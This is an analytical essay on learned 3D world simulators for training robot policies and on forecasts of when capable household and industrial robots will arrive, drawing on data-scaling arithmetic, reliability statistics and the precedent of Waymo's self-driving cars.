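*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, November 2026) reported that policies trained only on data from a learned simulator performed about as well as policies trained on real data. The simulator, called 3D World Simulator, predicts changes in a three-dimensional scene rather than in a flat picture. It divides a workspace about half a metre wide into a coarse grid, predicts the contents of each cell after the robot's next action, and converts the result into coloured particles. A program can then draw the scene from any viewpoint, including those of the cameras on the robot's moving wrists. Some particles represent readings from touch sensors on the fingertips. The simulator runs at 50 steps a second.

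Wang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator and 100 on a real two-armed robot for each of three tasks: plugging two parts together, folding a cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. They trained four kinds of policy, including π0.5, on each set of demonstrations and gave each trained policy 20 trials. Average success rates were similar for simulated and real data, though slightly lower with simulated data on the block task, which they attribute to a difficult camera angle. Even with the four policies combined, chance could account for a difference of about 15 percentage points on a task, so one source of data could still be better than the other.

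In the plug task, the other hand hid much of the socket from the camera. Policies trained on simulated images and touch did much better than policies trained on real images without touch. The simulator learned its touch readings from real sensors, so it could reproduce only the kinds of contact those sensors had already recorded.

Building the simulator took about 200 real recordings per task, or two hours of data, which is twice as many recordings as the 100 real demonstrations in the comparison. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), an earlier system for similar tasks, used about 600 recordings of play per task, which took one person around six hours to collect. A learned simulator reduces the total number of real recordings only if:

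$$\frac{s}{k} > r_0$$

- r₀ is the number of real recordings that built the simulator.
- s is the number of demonstrations made in it.
- k is the exchange rate between simulated and real demonstrations.

If k was about 1 in the 3D World Simulator's tests, 100 simulated demonstrations replaced 100 real ones, but building the simulator took 200 recordings. It would save recordings only after 200 simulated demonstrations per task, provided that extra demonstrations still helped by then. The simulator could become worthwhile sooner if the team also used it to test policies or to generate views from cameras they had never installed. The recordings used to build a simulator can also be rougher than demonstrations, because failed attempts are useful too.

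A simulator that covered many tasks would spread the work of building it over more uses. The team trained another version on 1,980 recordings of 198 everyday soft objects. Over simulations of 150 steps, its predictions were off by an average of about 12 millimetres for unfamiliar objects, compared with 10 for objects it had seen. That may be accurate enough for pushing a soft toy across a table, but not for fitting parts together. An online demonstration of the cloth simulator has a warning that the cloth "will look strange" if a visitor moves the arms to positions the training data didn't cover.

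RoboWorld and PlayWorld both use DROID's 350 hours of recordings, which other researchers had made for a different purpose. Any laboratory with the same arm and cameras can test another policy in such a simulator without recording anything new. A laboratory with a different robot would first have to collect its own data, and its robot would have to fail many times during recording if the simulator were to recognise failures.

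## What the evidence implies for forecasts of embodied AI

Synthetic data from physics simulators, video models or learned simulators should bring capable robots sooner. How much sooner depends on how quickly the stock of real data grows and whether a shortage of data is the main thing holding robots back. Forecasters of *embodied AI* (AI that controls a physical body) disagree about both.

### From a data assumption to a date

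Suppose a capable robot needs 100,000 years of data, as in Goldberg's comparison with language models, and developers start with the 57 years of data used to train GEN-1. In November 2025 Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per calendar year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the total amount of data doubled every year instead, it would take about 11 years.

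Now suppose that synthetic data makes each real hour worth m hours. The wait ends when the growing stock, multiplied by m, reaches the target:

$$m\,D_0\,2^{T/d} = D^{*} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = d\left(\log_2\frac{D^{*}}{D_0} - \log_2 m\right)$$

- D₀ is the starting stock of real data, and D* is the target.
- d is the time the stock takes to double.
- T is the wait.

Without synthetic data, m is 1 and the wait is 10.8 years. A constant multiplier m shortens the wait by log₂ m doublings, however large the target. A multiplier of 10 therefore shortens it by 3.3 doublings, to about 7.5 years, while the factor of 1.6 from DreamGen's simulated kitchen shortens it by two-thirds of a doubling, or about eight months. If collection never speeds up, a multiplier of 10 would shorten the wait far more, from 1,700 years to about 170.

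These figures only illustrate how the assumptions work, because nobody knows the right target. The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

| Target | Years of data | Constant rate | Yearly doubling | Yearly doubling, each hour worth ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text | 1,700 | 28 years | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Yao's 100 million hours | 11,400 | 190 years | 7.6 years | 4.3 years |
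| Goldberg's comparison | 100,000 | 1,700 years | 10.8 years | 7.5 years |
| All good, accessible text | 1.7 million | 29,000 years | 14.9 years | 11.5 years |

If the supply of robot data doubles every year, the choice of target moves the forecast date by ten years, while a tenfold multiplier from synthetic data moves it by about three. A forecaster who is unsure of the target therefore gains little from estimating precisely what synthetic data is worth.

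The growth rate is uncertain too. Generalist's stock of data nearly doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. The company described its collection as accelerating, but a steady 10,000 hours a week would have produced almost exactly that increase. Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that technologies almost never grow exponentially for long, with microchips as the great exception. If the stock doubled every year, developers would have to add about 29,000 years of data in the tenth year alone. That would take a large but possible workforce of about 170,000 people, each recording for 1,500 hours that year.

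Developers would also need much more computing power to use the data. GEN-0's training system could take in 6.85 years of recordings a day, so a single pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take 40 years.

Levine sees a smaller gap. He told Patel that Physical Intelligence's data was one to two orders of magnitude short of the datasets used to train models on text and images together. If the company's data doubled every year, that gap would close in three to seven years. He added that nobody knows whether robots need as much data as those models, and that he would rather ask how much they need to start doing useful work.

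### Dated forecasts

Patel pressed Levine in 2025 for a median estimate of when robots could run a household by themselves, and Levine settled on five years. Goldberg was far more cautious that September in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Another sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, covers the ten years to 2036. There is also a forecast from 112 members of a prediction site, in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning …*

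| Forecaster | What is forecast | Date | Assumption about simulation | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | A robot that runs a household | 2030 (median) | Useful once a model has learned from real data | Knowing which data makes robots reliable |
| Goldberg | Humanoid surgeons and butlers | Not before 2035 | Works for running and acrobatics, but not for dexterity | Data |
| Brooks | Robot hands in everyday use that compare well with human ones | After 2036 | Would need to include realistic touch | Touch, hardware and safety |
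| Metaculus forecasters | A general-purpose robot under 20,000 dollars that learns tasks from video | 74% chance before 2030 | None | Price and ability to learn |

The predictions conflict less than their dates suggest. In 2029, a company could sell a cheap robot that learns from video but is still too clumsy or unreliable to run a house. Levine's household robot has a much harder job. Its owner would tell it once to have dinner ready at six and the laundry done by Saturday, and it would work for six months or a year, checking in each week about the shopping. Levine thinks developers can teach robots more tasks by collecting more of the same data, but that making them fast, robust and sensible in unusual situations requires other kinds. He said his company did not yet fully know which.

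Goldberg's view of simulation looks weaker than it did in 2025. MolmoBot has handled unfamiliar objects after training on simulated demonstrations alone, and simulation-trained robots have fitted pegs into very tight holes. These results cover only rigid objects, so they don't refute his forecast about robot butlers. He had also told 80,000 Hours that recent breakthroughs were not enough for robots to handle objects as people do.

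In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects to the kind of data more than to the amount. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models, he argues, all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to record and transmit for people. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch, which a human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, then needed about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. If he is right, neither more video of people nor more generated video will produce dexterity.

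The woman in the experiment could still light the match, although she kept the feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. Ma and colleagues' robot managed clearances of 0.02 millimetres with only three numbers for touch, so some precise work needs very little of what a human hand can feel. Brooks's case is stronger for tasks that depend on touch because sight can't guide them, such as sorting several small objects inside one hand.

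In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also expects dexterous hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He thinks a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, will be expensive until at least 2035, and that even this date may be too early because nobody has shown such a robot in a laboratory. Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes are a partial answer to that objection.

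All three roboticists have a commercial interest in the outcome. Levine's company develops general-purpose policies, Goldberg's sells engineered parcel sorters, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

More extreme forecasts appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that humanoids would match human ability that year. He will almost certainly be wrong, because his company's GR00T 2, released in November, succeeded at new tasks only 40% of the time without demonstrations. Elon Musk says Tesla could sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, but it could do that even if the robot is not very capable. In Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, the chief executive of Neura Robotics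 predicts that robots will take over all physical work in two to five years.

*Media Monitor* also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the belief that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed. If they are right, the number of hours of data collected does not measure progress, and the doubling calculation cannot give a date.

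Investors forecast how many robots there will be more often than what robots will be able to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America projects three billion humanoids by 2060, a number that depends on regulation and cost as well as technology.

### Average success and dependable operation

Researchers usually report average success rates, but the owner of a household robot cares how often something goes wrong. Suppose that a robot does 50 small tasks a day, such as putting a plate in a cupboard, and that each succeeds independently with probability p. The developer also has to show that the robot is this reliable. If the true success rate were only p, a run of n successes would have a probability of pⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is higher, the developer needs:

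$$p^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p} \approx \frac{3}{1-p}$$

| Success per task | Failures at 50 tasks a day | Chance of a week without failure | Successes in a row needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 a day | Almost none | 30 |
| 99% | 1 every 2 days | 3% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 every 20 days | 70% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 every 200 days | 97% | 30,000 |

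A robot doing 50 household tasks a day would fail 22 times a day at Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, and once every two days at GEN-1's 99%. In a factory where a robot folds a box every 12 seconds, a 99% success rate would still mean three failures an hour, so somebody would have to stay nearby. GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row, which is evidence of a success rate above about 98.5%, provided that Generalist did not pick out a good run.

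At two minutes per trial, showing that a robot succeeds in 99.99% of attempts would take 1,000 hours of robot time for each task. A simulator could run the trials much faster, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly shows a success in one attempt out of a hundred, it cannot confirm that a robot fails only once in ten thousand.

Adding pretraining data may be an inefficient way to make robots reliable. If failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.2, the value used earlier to illustrate Generalist's scaling law, reducing them tenfold would take 100,000 times as much data, or nearly 17 doublings. Other methods may need far less. With about twice the data and changes to its training, GEN-1 failed 1% of the time on three jobs where GEN-0 had failed 36% of the time. But those jobs were narrow and repetitive, and no one has shown that the same methods work as well across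 the range of household tasks.

### The precedent of driving

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has combined heavy use of simulation with a large fleet on real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles may not describe the current cars.

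Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways six days later, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Nobody was hurt, and its cars continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

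A system can therefore perform well on average and still fail repeatedly in one situation, even with plenty of real and simulated data. A simulator can produce any number of construction zones, but its developers have to include the features that confuse the car. MolmoBot's developers had a similar problem when their robot encountered doors with handles on the right.

Waymo's cars also depend on people. Brooks describes remote staff who advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent the remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation. The staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

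A household robot company could easily face the same problem. Suppose that 1,000 robots each need a minute of help every five hours. Between three and four people, working without a break, could handle the average load. If a faulty update made every robot ask for a minute of help every ten minutes, the company would need 100 people. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for driverless cars because it determines whether they make a profit. He also points out that "self-driving" once meant that a car needed no such help. Anyone forecasting household robots should likewise specify how much remote help is allowed, because otherwise people could disagree about whether the same robot fulfills the forecast.

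### Will manipulation spread faster than driving?

Google took 16 years from the start of its self-driving project to carry paying passengers on freeways. Physical Intelligence was about a year old when Levine gave his estimate, so a household robot in 2030 would arrive about six years after the company was founded. Patel suggested that robots might instead follow the pattern of self-driving cars, with an impressive demonstration in five years and dependable robots ten years after that.

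Levine replied that 2025 was a much better starting point than 2009. Vision systems in 2009 could support a good demonstration but failed in unfamiliar surroundings, and no car could have inferred what a slippery-floor sign implied. Models can now make such guesses reasonably well without first experiencing the hazard. This is a good reason to expect robots to progress faster than self-driving cars did in their early years. But recognizing a hazard most of the time is much easier than responding correctly almost every time, and Waymo's cars still drove into closed lanes in 2026 even though the company had access to the same advances.

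His argument that robots can correct many of their mistakes has more experimental support. Retrying raised the success rate of Yin and colleagues' robot from 22% to 85% with the peg, but only from 6% to 15% with the drawer, because the robot had not mastered the movement the drawer required. Retrying also doesn't help after a robot has left a pan on a lit stove or dropped the person it was lifting out of bed.

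Levine also expects robots to start with narrow jobs and expand, as coding assistants did when they went from completing functions to writing most of a code change. A robot might make coffee at first and later run the coffee shop. Self-driving cars expanded this way too, but slowly, because each new kind of road brought its own rare situations. Household work also involves thousands of tasks, while driving is one. Robots that handle objects are therefore likely to do paid work sooner than self-driving cars did, as parcel-sorting robots already have, but could take longer to cover most of the work people want done.

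### Forecasts by kind of task

A single date for capable robots hides large differences between tasks. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports a survey in which AI experts estimated that robots could do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033. The estimates for dishes, cooking, ironing and laundry were all between 43% and 47%. Later evidence suggests that estimates should differ much more between tasks, because simulation supplies nearly everything a robot needs for some tasks and very little for others.

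Walking depends least on real data. Robots trained in simulation already walk well, and the remaining problem is making full-sized humanoids safe around people. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from one. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so its motors must use at least eight times the energy to keep it upright, and its legs can hit someone hard if it falls. An industrial robot's stop button cuts the power, but doing that to a balancing robot can make it fall.

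Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids working in care homes in 2036 in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, and warn that this will remain fiction without progress on safety. Walking robots can work before then in places where people keep their distance. Robots probably won't be able to provide physical care for frail people until the later 2030s, and more training on simulated walking would do little to bring that forward.

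Simulation can also supply most of the data for picking up rigid objects and putting them down, at a few dollars an hour. The main constraints are reliability and cost. MolmoBot's 79% success rate in unfamiliar rooms would be far too low for a warehouse, but a company can improve reliability with engineering, practice on the job and occasional human help, as Ambi has done with parcels. Robots of this kind are likely to spread through warehouses and stockrooms before 2030. Homes will take longer, because one household has too few objects to move to justify an expensive machine.

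The outlook for contact-rich work depends on how much the workplace varies. At fixed stations, robots using force sensing and simulated practice have inserted parts with about 95% success, and robots trained on an hour of robot data after large-scale pretraining have folded boxes with 99% success. Factories can therefore adopt such robots one job at a time, starting in the late 2020s. A plumber handles corroded fittings in dark, cramped spaces that nobody has measured or simulated. Robots are held back from that kind of work mainly by a lack of real contact recordings and better hands, and it is more reasonable to expect them to do it in the 2030s.

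Open-ended housework is the hardest to forecast because it combines the other three and also requires planning, memory and judgement. How much data it needs depends on whether robots can combine skills they already have. A robot that has 50 skills and can do any three in sequence could attempt 125,000 different routines. If each routine required its own demonstrations, nobody could record them all.

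There are early signs that robots can combine the skills they learn. Levine described a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two shirts and put one back, which surprised its developers. According to *Media Monitor*, Physical Intelligence's later π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. These anecdotes are encouraging, but the best success rates in unfamiliar homes and on new tasks are still around 50%.

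Levine's date of 2030 is plausible for a robot that does many chores with someone available to help. A robot that runs a house alone for six months is more likely in the middle or late 2030s. Robots may well enter homes before they can run one alone. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that the home may be their first destination, and Brooks noted in January that companies' announced plans for homes all relied on remote operators.

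The table lists observations that should change these forecasts.

| Kind of task | Expect it earlier if | Expect it later if |
|---|---|---|
| Walking near people | Full-sized humanoids fall in independent tests without endangering anyone nearby | Injuries increase as companies deploy more robots |
| Rigid pick-and-place | A policy trained in simulation completes thousands of trials in unfamiliar rooms with a 99.9% success rate | Ten times as much simulated data leaves real success near 80% |
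| Contact-rich work | A policy trained with simulated touch finds and connects unfamiliar cables, using its own cameras | Each new part still needs its own measurements or hours of real data |
| Open-ended housework | Robots do chores missing from their training data, and need less human help each month | Each new chore needs new demonstrations, or the number of remote helpers grows as fast as the number of robots |

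Some evidence about cost and reliability will arrive soon. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, listed its shares in November 2026. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the company to give quarterly updates on demand, safety problems and how well the robots perform compared with human workers. The first disclosures show that Agility's newest robots charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their high cost still limits adoption.
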